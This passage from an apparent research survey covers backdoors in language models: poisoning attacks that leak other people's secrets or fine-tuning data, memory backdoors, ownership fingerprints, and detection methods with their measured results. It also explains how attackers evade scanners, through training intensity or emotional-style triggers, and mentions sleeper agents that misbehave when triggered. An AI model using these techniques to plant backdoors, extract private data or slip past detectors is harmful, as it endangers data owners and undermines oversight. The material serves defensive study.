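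The answer may also depend on the model's design. *BadEngram* (2026) tested a backdoor in a model that retrieves entries from a separate memory component as it processes text. Replacing the entries retrieved by the trigger with those a clean input would have retrieved reduced the attack success rate to 0.15% or less. The rest of the model still received the trigger, so this backdoor depended on the stored entries.

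### How much repetition each needs

Repetition strengthens both backdoors and memorised passages, but it is unclear which needs more. Sakarvadia and colleagues measured both in the same models, but those models were very small. Separate experiments on larger models seem to conflict with their result and suggest that backdoors need more repetition. Wei and colleagues detected exact recall at 16 copies, whereas the gibberish backdoor needed more than 100 poisoned documents. However, a detectable rise in recall is much easier to achieve than a backdoor that works reliably, and the models, datasets and text lengths all differed.

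The earlier evidence that a larger corpus dilutes memorisation but not backdoors also comes from separate experiments. A direct test would insert both poisoned examples and text to be memorised into the training data of the same large models and vary the number of copies. *Apertus* took a step towards this by adding harmless poisoned examples and canaries to the pretraining data of a public model, but kept the number of poisoned examples very low.

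### Poisoned data that exposes someone else's secret

An attacker who can add text to a training set may be able to learn secrets that other people contributed to it. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed this with small versions of GPT-2 trained on 3 million tokens of Wikipedia text containing a random six-digit number. Without poisoning, the attacker needed a median of 9,018 guesses to find the number. With 64 poisoned insertions, the median fell to 230.

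In that test the attacker also chose the text before the secret, which would rarely be possible in practice. When the attacker knew this text but could not choose it, poisoning raised the average exposure from 7.4 to 9.2 bits. This cut the number of guesses needed by a factor of about 3.5, compared with 39 when the attacker chose the text.

The poison makes the model confident in wrong answers, so that the true secret changes the model's behaviour more than it otherwise would. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the attacker can't simply increase memorisation by adding copies of a suspected secret, because the model would then memorise it whether or not it was in the victim's data, and the attacker would learn nothing.

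A newer attack makes the model output the secret itself. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026), the attacker knows the format of a record, such as a form that contains a social security number, but has never seen the number. When the attacker could only add training data, up to 86% of the secrets leaked from language models. When the attacker also controlled the training algorithm, the figure reached 100%.

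*Do Backdoors Assist Membership Inference Attacks?* (2023) found that ordinary backdoors changed the success of membership inference less than poisoning aimed at the target records did. A backdoor does not necessarily do much harm to privacy.

### Pretrained models that leak later fine-tuning data

An attacker can also alter a pretrained model and publish it. A company might then download the model, fine-tune it on private records and let customers query it. The attacker has no direct access to those records, but can query the fine-tuned model like any other customer.

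In *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024), the attacker has certain records and wants to know whether a company used them to fine-tune a language model. The attacker alters the model so that it memorises these records before the company downloads it. Fine-tuning then reinforces the records that are in the company's data, while the model tends to forget the others. The researchers tried this on a model with 125 million parameters, using a test that wrongly flagged 1% of the records that were not in the data. The backdoor raised the share of used records correctly flagged from 4.9% to 87.4% for a set of personal details, and from 2.4% to 93.3% for hospital records.

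The improvement makes a flag much stronger evidence that a record was in the company's data. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidate records were in the data. At the rates for personal details, the test would flag about 87 of these and 99 of the others, so a flagged record would have a 47% chance of having been in the data. Without the alteration, the chance would be about 5%.

Rashid, Liu and colleagues (2025) went further in *Forget to Flourish* and recovered the records' text. Their attacker knows roughly the first fifth of each record and prepares the model by unlearning. Training on slightly altered copies of a text normally helps a model to generalise instead of memorising. Making the model unlearn altered copies has the opposite effect, so it memorises the real text more strongly during fine-tuning. The attack recovered 177 of 500 news texts from Llama 2 7B, compared with 93 without unlearning,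 and 32 of 500 records with personal details, compared with 8.

The company's own choices mattered at least as much as the attack. When the researchers fine-tuned the altered model with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, it revealed only 18 of the news texts and 5 of the personal records. Including each personal record 15 times in the data, rather than once, raised the number the altered model revealed from 32 to 430. The researchers did not run this test on an unaltered model, so it does not show how much data would leak from repetition alone.

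*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest combination of a backdoor and memorisation. A model's provider trains it to respond to a special instruction by repeating user queries from its training data. After a company fine-tunes the model, the same instruction makes it repeat the company's queries. In one test, the attacker fully recovered 76.3% of 5,000 queries, and 94.9% when the attacker knew their opening words. More than 99% of the company's queries were absent from the data used to plant the backdoor, so the model had learned to repeat training queries in general, including those it memorised during the company's fine-tuning. The attack depends on the model being trained to predict the queries as well as the answers, which several popular fine-tuning programs do by default.

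### Models built to store records

Some attacks modify a model so that it stores its fine-tuning data. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in a separate paper also called *Privacy Backdoors*, edited a pretrained model's weights to create "data traps". Each trap copies one fine-tuning example into the weights and then shuts off so that later training does not overwrite it. The researchers recovered several sentences almost perfectly from a version of BERT fine-tuned to classify questions, but they needed the fine-tuned weights to read the traps. With queries alone, they could reconstruct examples only from much simpler models. The traps also reduced the models' accuracy.

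In a memory backdoor, the attacker tampers with the victim's training process but cannot copy the data out directly. In *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks*, Luzon, Amit and colleagues (2024) therefore made the model store chosen records, each with its own trigger, so that an attacker could later retrieve them one query at a time. They tested a language model with 783 million parameters on two datasets. With 10,000 programming examples, the model returned working equivalents of 96%. The researchers used another language model to judge equivalence, so this figure does not measure word-for-word copying. With 5,000 general instruction examples, only 27% of the outputs were nearly perfect.

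### Fingerprints that prove ownership

Model owners also plant triggers for a legitimate purpose, to identify copies of their models. If someone copies a model and sells it under another name, the owner can enter a secret trigger and check for the expected response. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes these fingerprints as backdoors repurposed to protect copyright. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) names two examples: Instructional Fingerprinting, which is meant to survive fine-tuning, and Chain&Hash, which uses cryptographic techniques to choose the fingerprints. *DNF* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a fingerprint that worked every time in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, without making them less useful.

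Dataset owners can use the same idea. Bouaziz and colleagues propose their secret prompts and responses as a way to show that someone trained a model on a protected dataset. Luzon and colleagues suggest that people could put memory backdoors in their own data for the same purpose.

A fingerprint resembles the intentional but non-malicious flaws in the 1994 software taxonomy. It breaks none of the owner's requirements, but a customer who forbids undisclosed behaviour could reasonably call it a flaw. An attacker can also use a fingerprint. Zhang and colleagues describe an additional backdoor that lets the malicious provider recognise which deployed models descend from the altered one.

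### What "intentional" describes

Nearly all these attacks belong in the same cell of the earlier table of how flaws arise and how they do harm, because someone plants a flaw and an attacker exploits it. They differ in whether the attacker chose the content that the model stores.

| Case | What someone planted | Who chose the stored content | Place in the earlier table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data (Tramèr and colleagues; Al Mamun and colleagues) | A stronger response to a secret | The victim, whose secret the attacker does not know | Intentional, exploited by an attacker |
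| Model that reveals membership (Wen and colleagues) | Memorised copies of the target records | The attacker, who already has the records | Intentional, exploited by an attacker |
| Model prepared by unlearning (Rashid and colleagues) | A stronger tendency to memorise certain records | The victim, though the attacker knows how each record begins | Intentional, exploited by an attacker |
| Backdoor that repeats queries (Zhang and colleagues) | A rule for reading out stored text | The victim | Intentional for the rule and unintentional for the memorised queries, both exploited by an attacker |
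| Data traps (Feng and Tramèr) | Storage for later examples | The victim | Intentional, exploited by an attacker |
| Memory backdoor (Luzon and colleagues) | Storage with a trigger for each record | The attacker, who selects from the victim's data | Intentional, exploited by an attacker |
| Ownership fingerprint (Xu and colleagues) | A trigger and its response | The owner | Intentional, but outside the table if it breaks no requirement |

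A flaw should be called intentional if someone changed the data, the weights or the training process to make the model store or reveal text, even if the text belongs to somebody else. The attacker need not have chosen the text, since many attackers who made such changes did not know what the model would store. Deliberately exploiting a flaw that nobody planted does not make the flaw intentional.

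Under this definition, one leak sometimes counts as two flaws. In the attack that repeats queries, the provider planted the backdoor, but the company's ordinary fine-tuning made the model memorise the queries. The flaws also need separate remedies, because removing the backdoor would leave the queries in the weights.

Even with a definition, it can be impossible to identify what caused a particular leak. In the unlearning experiment, the altered model revealed 177 news texts and the unaltered one revealed 93, so roughly half of the leaks might have happened without an attack. A company that finds one of its records in a model's output could fine-tune a trusted copy of the original model on the same data to estimate the attack's overall effect, but it might still not know why that record leaked.

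## Detecting a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A tester who suspects that a downloaded model has a backdoor usually knows neither the trigger nor the target behaviour. Guessing triggers one by one is impractical because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives 32,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²², possible strings of five tokens. At a million strings per second, a tester would need about a billion years to try them all. Ordinary test prompts cover almost none of these strings, and an attacker can pick one that nobody would type by accident.

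The search is easier than you would expect from these numbers, because a tester may not need the exact trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, gave backdoored models random selections of the trigger's tokens. In the smallest models (270 million parameters), a single trigger token set off the backdoor about half the time. Planting a backdoor also changes the model's weights and what it memorises, and most detection methods look for traces of these changes.

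### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion replaces blind guessing with a guided search. Suppose a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative. The tester collects negative reviews and searches for a string t that makes the model label all of them positive when it is present. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, give the quantity that the search minimises, which in simplified form is:

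loss(t) = average of −log p(target label | x with t added), over texts x that belong to another label

The search starts from an arbitrary candidate trigger t, calculates how a small change to t would affect the loss, and moves t in the direction that lowers it. Tokens are discrete, so the search adjusts embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, and converts the result back into tokens at the end. The tester repeats the search for every label. If a short string produces a very low loss for one label, the model probably has a backdoor.

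A film-review classifier needs only two searches, one for each label, but a chatbot can write anything, and the tester does not know which output to search for. Even if the attacker's target output were only three tokens long, there would be about 33 trillion possibilities, each needing its own search.

Triggers are hard to find even when the attacker's goal is known. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and searched for the triggers knowing the goal, such as making the model comply with harmful requests. A gradient-guided search found strings that had this effect, but they were general jailbreaks, and it recovered none of the planted triggers. The researchers then recovered 42% of the triggers by scanning the vocabulary for tokens that sharply changed how much the model relied on the weights that carry out refusals.

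They also tried the simplest method, which was to add each of about 12,000 tokens to harmful requests and count how often the model complied. In most models the planted trigger scored highly, but so did many other tokens, because the poisoning had made the models easier to jailbreak in general. A tester could tell that something was wrong with these models but could not identify the trigger.

### Microsoft's scanner

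Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft avoid searching the whole vocabulary by extracting candidate triggers from the model itself. Their scanner needs only the model's files and has four steps.

The scanner begins by making the model leak its fine-tuning data. It supplies only the formatting that comes before a user's message, and the model writes what follows. In the poisoned examples the trigger came at the start of the user's message, so a model that has memorised those examples often writes the trigger. The scanner collects 510 outputs with different decoding settings. On average, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the type of backdoor.

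In the second step, the scanner looks for strings that recur in these outputs, with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It groups outputs that share short runs of characters and keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs. It then joins overlapping runs into longer strings and takes the strings from the largest group.

In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and puts each piece in front of a few harmless prompts. It gives each candidate a score:

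score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × log-probability of the normal answer

- **Attention** measures how much information the model passes from the candidate to the rest of the prompt. Little passed from a real trigger, as if the model were processing it separately.
- **Entropy** measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. A trigger for a fixed sentence makes the output almost certain, so entropy falls.
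- **The log-probability of the normal answer** shows how likely the model still is to write what it would have written without the candidate. A trigger makes that answer unlikely.

A real trigger should lower all three terms, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three terms. The full formula also penalises candidates that merely make the model stop writing or repeat one token.

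The last step checks whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. For backdoors that produce a fixed output, the scanner gives the model 24 easy questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the main ingredient in guacamole. If adding a candidate makes the answers much more alike, the scanner reports a backdoor. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it runs a program that looks for known types of security hole, and reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share of insecure code.

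### How well the scanner worked

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models backdoored to write a fixed sentence and 5 of the 6 backdoored to write insecure code, the behaviour studied in *Sleeper Agents*. In the fixed-sentence test, it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

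When the scanner failed, the trigger either did not survive the second step or was not among the ten best candidates. In several failures, the top candidate was a piece of the memorised target sentence. One of the five successes with insecure code is ambiguous, because the scanner found a fragment of code that looked nothing like the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this fragment as a loose version of the trigger, but it could instead be a weakness that nobody planted.

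The scanner was compared with two other recent methods, BAIT and ICLScan. BAIT searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. It tries each token as the first word of a possible target and extends it with the tokens that the model considers most likely across many harmless prompts. This can reveal a fixed target sentence because, even without the trigger, a backdoored model strongly predicts each word of the target from the words before it. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies them, since backdoored models tend to pick up a second backdoor more easily than clean models do. The table shows detection rates for the three families of fixed-output models on which all the methods finished within 24 hours.

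| Model | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

ICLScan did worst even though the researchers gave it the exact target sentence. The gap between BAIT and the scanner is less certain. The scanner results cover 6 or 12 models per family, but BAIT's rates don't match any whole number of models out of 6 or 12 (92.3% is 12 out of 13). A difference of one or two models also means little in samples this small.

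The test conditions favoured the scanner. All 41 fixed-output models had the same trigger and the same target sentence, and half of the examples in the dataset used to poison them contained the trigger. A model is much more likely to memorise and leak a trigger from such a dataset than from 250 documents in a pretraining corpus. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested a version of the leakage step alone on six backdoored models. It ranked 72,558 tokens by how much more often a backdoored model wrote them than its clean original did, and no trigger token ranked higher than 2,950th. This suggests that leakage is unreliable as the only source of candidates, but it does not refute Microsoft's results, because the complete scanner looks for longer strings and then checks them.

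The scanner also relies on more assumptions about the target behaviour than its description suggests. The tester does not need to know the target sentence, but the final step uses one check for fixed outputs and another for insecure code, and the researchers weighted the three scores differently for each. Detecting a backdoor that leaks passwords would require another check. Hughes and colleagues argue that this problem is general. Any chatbot switches to Spanish after "Respond Spanish:", which works much like a backdoor, so a tester who looks for every string that changes a model's behaviour will never finish. In their view, defenders therefore have to decide which behaviours they are worried about before they start. Microsoft's results weaken this claim for fixed outputs, since few legitimate phrases make a model give the same answer to every question, but the claim seems right for subtler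 behaviours.

### What a positive result is worth

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the scanner wrongly flagged a share f of all clean models, the chance of no false alarms among 13 would be (1 − f)¹³. This chance is 5% when f is 20.6%, so the result is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a false-positive rate of up to about 21%.

Even a much lower false-positive rate would cause trouble for a site that hosts many models. Suppose the site scans 10,000 models, 10 of which have a backdoor, with a false-positive rate of 5%. The scanner detects 88% of fixed-output backdoors, so it would find about 9 of the 10 backdoored models. It would also flag about 500 of the 9,990 clean ones. Fewer than 2% of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

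The false-positive rate would have to fall below 0.09% for half of the flagged models to be backdoored. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing about 3,400 clean models without a false positive.

A flag from this scanner is still more useful than a bare score, because it comes with a string that a person can try out. In the same example, a negative result lowers the chance that a model has a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 8,000, but only if the backdoors resemble the ones that Microsoft tested.

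### Monitoring a model's activations

Some methods check for a backdoor while the model is running. One such method uses a probe, a simple classifier whose input is the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes a prompt. A linear probe calculates w·h + b, where h is the list of activations and w and b are learned from labelled examples, and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) used linear probes to accurately distinguish normal from backdoored behaviour in sleeper agents.

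A probe tests whether a particular prompt is setting off bad behaviour, so it can protect a model in use. It can't reveal a backdoor before release unless the tester happens to enter the trigger.

Probes may also transfer poorly to other backdoors. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) applied two versions of this approach to backdoors that the probes had not been trained on. They measured how often a random prompt with a trigger scored higher than a random prompt without one, so guessing would give 50%. Across six models, the averages ranged from 40% to 74%.

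Mahmoud and colleagues looked for internal features that many backdoors share. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They ran a clean model and a backdoored one on the same triggered prompts and recorded which features changed most. They did this for three backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and found five features that ranked among the ten most changed for at least two of the backdoors.

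These features help cause the behaviour. An unrelated backdoor made the model misjudge the sentiment of a text. Suppressing one of the features lowered this backdoor's success by 96%, and strengthening another made the model misjudge 89% of prompts that contained no trigger. The effects were much weaker when the researchers had planted the backdoor by editing weights directly.

The approach is promising as a detector but not yet accurate. The researchers trained a classifier on the features of a single jailbreak backdoor and applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. It ranked triggered prompts above clean ones 60% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. They needed triggered prompts and a clean copy of the model to find the features. A defender could get both by planting a backdoor in their own copy, but detection would then depend on real attackers' backdoors using the same features.

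### Comparing a model with its original

Many models suspected of having a backdoor are fine-tuned versions of a public model. A tester who has the original can, without knowing the trigger, investigate what the fine-tuning changed. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. One of their backdoors made the model bring up whales in otherwise normal answers.

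Their best method starts by subtracting the original weights from the suspect's. For each matrix that writes to the model's running internal state, it splits the difference into separate directions:

W_suspect − W_original = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u is a direction in which the altered matrix now pushes the internal state, the matching v is the pattern of activity that causes the push, and σ is the strength of the push. The method takes the four strongest directions from each matrix and estimates which words each one makes more likely in the output. With the whale backdoor, a whale-related word ranked first on the combined list of 72,558 tokens. In 11 of 12 settings, a word that named the backdoor's behaviour was among the first ten.

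Another method in the study compares only the two models' outputs on ordinary text. It also ranked a whale word first, because poisoning had slightly raised the probability of such words everywhere, even though the model hardly ever used them without the trigger. An attacker can remove this trace by adding a penalty during fine-tuning for giving whale words any noticeable probability on clean prompts. When the study tested this, the highest-ranked whale word dropped to 8,582nd place, but the comparison of weights still ranked one first.

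The weight comparison has different weaknesses. When the researchers reordered and rescaled the units inside the network without changing its behaviour, the highest-ranked whale word fell from 1st to 101st. It fell to 261st when they trained only the matrices that read the internal state, not those that write to it. Neither change affected the output comparison. No single method withstood all of these evasions, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both kinds of comparison. An attacker might also combine the evasions, although a model whose units are all in a different order from the original's should arouse suspicion.

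The score in these experiments depends on knowing which word to look for. A real tester would have to decide whether any word on a list was suspicious, and a list headed by "whale" would look the same for a model without a backdoor that had been fine-tuned to discuss marine life. To test how much the methods respond to fine-tuning in general, the researchers trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. For one version of a backdoor that switched off refusals, the control showed the same warning signs as the backdoored model.

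The same problem affected a method for finding the trigger. It ranked a trigger word first or second in four of six models, but also ranked it highly in the matching controls. The method had found a word the model had learned to recognise, so a tester would still need to check whether the word activated anything. In all the backdoored models, poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. A small number of poisoned examples in a large, legitimate dataset would probably be much harder to detect.

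### Lazarus and blind audits

In most of these studies, the people who planted the backdoors also ran the detectors and could adjust them knowing the answers. A blind test, such as a competition, is closer to a real audit because the searcher does not know the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe the method that won a contest to find planted triggers. It ranked tokens by how far fine-tuning had moved their embeddings. When they tried it on their own models, it did poorly, ranking the trigger tokens between 40th and 8,106th. The method cannot work if fine-tuning does not change the embeddings, as with LoRA.

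*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger blind test on models with Lazarus backdoors. Lazarus, the neuron-editing technique mentioned earlier, takes dormant neurons in the model's last layer, which have almost no effect on normal outputs, and edits each to produce one token of the attacker's command when the trigger is present. In a model with 8 billion parameters, editing seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in that layer was enough. The edited model predicted the full command in at least 98.8% of recorded sessions that contained the trigger and in none of those without it. The damage to ordinary performance is easy to overlook, with an edited Qwen model completing 37 of 88 command-line tasks, compared with 41 for the original.

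The researchers asked two AI systems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to audit 114 edited models and 103 unedited ones. Each audit covered one model and lasted up to two hours. The auditors could inspect the weights and run the model, but did not have the original weights, the trigger, the command or any hint about where to look.

| Auditor | Actual state of the model | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
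|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited (114) | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Clean (103) | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited (114) | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Clean (103) | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Astra found more of the backdoors than Opus but would not declare any model clean. Opus did, but wrongly cleared 41% of the edited ones. False alarms were rare for both, but if 1 in 1,000 models had a backdoor, only about 7% of those flagged at Astra's rates would have one. The edited models were all variants of three originals with the same kind of edit, so the test does not show how well the auditors would detect a backdoor that comes from poisoned data.

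Zeng and colleagues also built an automatic detector. They based it partly on what the AI auditors had looked for and partly on their own knowledge of how Lazarus alters weights. It looks for neurons with unusually large or small weights and for neurons that push strongly towards a single token. On models not used in its training, it caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones, again without the original weights.

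*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the study's authors, as saying that reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights and that no scan can prove a model safe. The study recommends such a comparison but does not measure how well it works. If the model is supposed to be an exact copy, the comparison is trivial, since any difference reveals tampering. If it is a fine-tuned version, every weight may differ for legitimate reasons. Zeng and colleagues expect Lazarus to stand out even then, because fine-tuning changes many weights a little and Lazarus changes a few by a lot. That pattern would not help detect a backdoor planted through fine-tuning, because its changes would be spread out like legitimate ones.

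### Testing a model through its outputs alone

A customer who can only send prompts to a model cannot use any method that reads weights or activations. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) proposes "self-feeding" for this situation. The tester enters an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, and keeps sending the model's latest reply as the next prompt. Hasan and Hossain expected the text to drift towards the fine-tuning data and eventually include a trigger.

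They tried 20 starting prompts on each of six backdoored models, with up to ten steps per prompt. Self-feeding set off a backdoor in five of the six. Only 23 of the 120 chains (19.2%) succeeded, but a tester needs just one success per model. The success rate varied greatly between models, from half of the chains for Qwen 3 to none for Gemma 3. If every chain instead had an independent 19.2% chance, 20 chains would expose a model 98.6% of the time (1 − 0.808²⁰). Repeating the same prompt ten times set off the backdoor for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model.

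This experiment's setup made backdoors even easier to detect than Microsoft's did. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, and many of the triggers were ordinary requests, such as asking to see login details, that could plausibly come up in a conversation. A chain of replies is much less likely to produce a random string of symbols. The backdoored models also printed the name of an attack, which a keyword search could pick up.

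The keyword search caused two false alarms on the clean version of Llama 3.2, which mentioned surveillance while discussing image recognition and in a science-fiction story. Hasan and Hossain report a precision of 92%, since 23 of the 25 flagged chains came from backdoored models. Counted by model, the method flagged five of six backdoored models and one of six clean ones. Stopping after four steps removed the false alarms and still flagged the same five backdoored models, but the researchers chose that limit after seeing the results.

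### Backdoors that evade detection

An attacker who expects a scan can change how they train the backdoor. Yan and colleagues tested this on three detectors for text classifiers. Two used trigger inversion, and the third was a meta-classifier, trained on clean and backdoored models to distinguish the two using statistics of their weights. On models from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition, the detectors caught 69% to 81% of the backdoored models.

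The researchers then planted backdoors with different training intensities. Conservative training used fewer poisoned examples and smaller updates, and stopped as soon as the backdoor worked. Aggressive training used larger updates and continued for 200 passes through the data. Each approach made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of 18 comparisons. In one case, the meta-classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

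Trigger inversion failed for a different reason at each extreme. In a conservatively trained model, the search could approach the trigger, but the loss there was too high to identify it (about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training). In an aggressively trained model, the backdoor responded only to the exact trigger, so the loss around it was almost flat and the search had no slope to follow. These were small classifiers, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with Microsoft's scanner. But Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore approximate versions of its trigger, which would remove one of the properties that make their search easier.

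The attacker can also use a trigger that is not a fixed string. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, rewrote 1% of a fine-tuning dataset in an emotional style, such as angry and impatient, while keeping the meaning of each request. The resulting backdoors responded to the style rather than to particular words, and succeeded more than 98% of the time on the four main models tested. Filtering out suspicious words and grouping similar training examples did not stop them. Microsoft's scanner would have no recurring string to find, and its developers say it focuses mainly on fixed triggers.

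Methods that look for the behaviour instead of the trigger have an advantage when the trigger is a topic with no fixed wording. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a model to bring up whales whenever a prompt concerned classical music, and their weight comparison still ranked a whale-related word fourth.

Yan and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that, under specific assumptions, some backdoors are infeasible to detect even with better methods. One part of the proof concerns testers who can only query a classifier, and assumes that secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a string that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a hidden check to the classifier so that only inputs with a valid signature trigger the backdoor. A tester without the key cannot construct such an input. The attack works with any classifier,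 but a tester who can inspect the model might notice the check.

The other part covers testers who have the complete model and its training data. It applies only to certain simple networks that use randomly chosen features, and it assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems, such as continuous learning with errors. The attacker trains the network normally but secretly chooses the "random" numbers so that they contain a backdoor. Neither part shows that a backdoor planted in a chatbot through poisoned text is undetectable. But if the assumptions hold, no efficient scanner can find every backdoor in every kind of model.

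## Backdoor-like triggers that nobody planted, and how to tell them apart

A tester can find a working trigger in a model that nobody has tampered with. This weakness is called a natural backdoor. Ordinary training data contains accidental correlations, and a model that relies on one may change its output whenever a certain word or pattern appears.

Suppose one word happens to appear mostly in the negative reviews in a set of film reviews. A classifier trained on them can lower its training loss by using the word to predict a negative label, even if the word has nothing to do with the film's quality. If the classifier relies on the word heavily enough, adding it to a glowing review changes the predicted label to negative. A poisoned classifier behaves the same way, except that an attacker created the correlation.

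### Natural backdoors in older models

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, looked for such triggers in models that other people had trained on clean data and published. Adding the word "tomatoes" made one sentiment classifier mislabel 90% of test reviews. Image classifiers had the same weakness. In one, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the picture, made it assign 94% of 50,000 photographs to a class the researchers chose.

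Two years later, in *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues reported 315 natural backdoors in 54 models (40 image classifiers and 14 text models). Every model had at least one. Three scanners designed for planted backdoors found only 24, 53 and 65 in the same models. Nobody had planted these backdoors, so a working trigger does not prove that a model was tampered with.

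The total of 315 depends on a generous definition. One type of trigger covers half of a picture with part of another, and the researchers acknowledge that a changed label is unsurprising in that case. The "tomatoes" example is more worrying, because it would not change a human reader's mind about the review.

To investigate the cause, Tao and colleagues trained three image classifiers, each on a different random 80% of the same dataset. Triggers found in one classifier worked 81% to 96% of the time on the other two. This suggests that the triggers came largely from patterns in the shared data.

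### Natural triggers in code models

Natural backdoors are weaker in models that write text than in models that choose labels. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, June 2026) tested 44 combinations of model, task and target output. The tasks were detecting security defects and searching for, summarising and repairing code. The paper used trigger inversion to find variable and function names that changed a model's answer. Programmers can choose these names freely, so renaming a variable should not affect whether code is safe.

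For defect detection, the natural triggers succeeded on 3% to 74% of inputs, depending on the model and the target label, while planted triggers succeeded almost 100% of the time. The natural triggers succeeded on 1% to 22% of inputs for summarising code and 1% to 9% for repairing it. Chen and colleagues call natural backdoors prevalent, which is fair for defect detection but less so for the other two tasks, where some triggers worked only 1% of the time and barely count as backdoors.

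They also compared activations in CodeBERT, a small model for code. In the deeper layers of a poisoned copy, inputs with the planted trigger formed a cluster separate from clean inputs, while in a clean copy, inputs with a natural trigger stayed mixed with the others. In the last layer, the planted trigger moved an input's activations an average distance of 7.82, and the natural trigger moved them 2.82. A detector that looks for separate clusters would therefore tend to miss natural backdoors. However, the natural triggers also worked less often, which could account for some of the difference.

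Triggers found on one model often worked on others fine-tuned on the same data, though usually less well. The researchers had no access to GPT-3.5's weights, so they trained a small model to imitate its code summaries and searched that model for triggers. Of the four triggers they looked for, one did not work even on the small model, two failed on GPT-3.5, and the fourth worked on GPT-3.5 in 12% of cases.

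Chen and colleagues traced the triggers to biased data. For each token, they calculated x, the share of its occurrences that came with the target output, and compared it with the average μ and standard deviation σ for all tokens:

z = (x − μ) / σ

They counted a token as biased if its z was above 3. Every trigger they examined for code search and summarising in CodeBERT contained at least one biased token. One search trigger, "align_FN_loads_sam_filename", was meant to push code up the results of searches that mention "file". Its biased token was "filename", with a z of 6.5. The full trigger moved code to an average position 31% of the way down the results. Without "filename", the average position was 41%, so the trigger lost much of its effect.

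On their own, though, biased tokens were only slightly more effective than random ones. The triggers needed particular combinations that the search had found. Changing seven training settings, such as the learning rate, made little difference. Biased data is therefore a likely cause but not a complete explanation.

Four of the five defences tested did not work consistently. Without a defence, the natural triggers for defect detection in CodeBERT succeeded 37.7% of the time on average. Filtering suspicious examples out of the training data with a statistical language model raised the rate to 43.6%, and a training method meant to stop models from overfitting to triggers raised it to 47.1%. Removing examples with unusual activations lowered it to 23.6%, and removing suspicious tokens from the input lowered it to 15.4%, but neither was reliable across tasks. The fifth defence, unlearning, trains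 the model on examples that contradict a known trigger. It lowered the rate to 1.9%, but can only remove triggers that someone has already found.

Chen and colleagues also state that standard defences are "generally effective" against planted backdoors, which is too broad. Hu and colleagues' largest model and the sleeper agents kept their backdoors through several stages of later training. That training was not designed to remove backdoors, but purpose-built detectors have failed too, for example when Yan and colleagues changed how intensively they trained the backdoor. The claim may hold for small code models with a fixed trigger word, the kind of attack the defences were built for, but a skilled attacker's backdoor could be as hard to remove as a natural one.

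### Optimised inputs and glitch tokens

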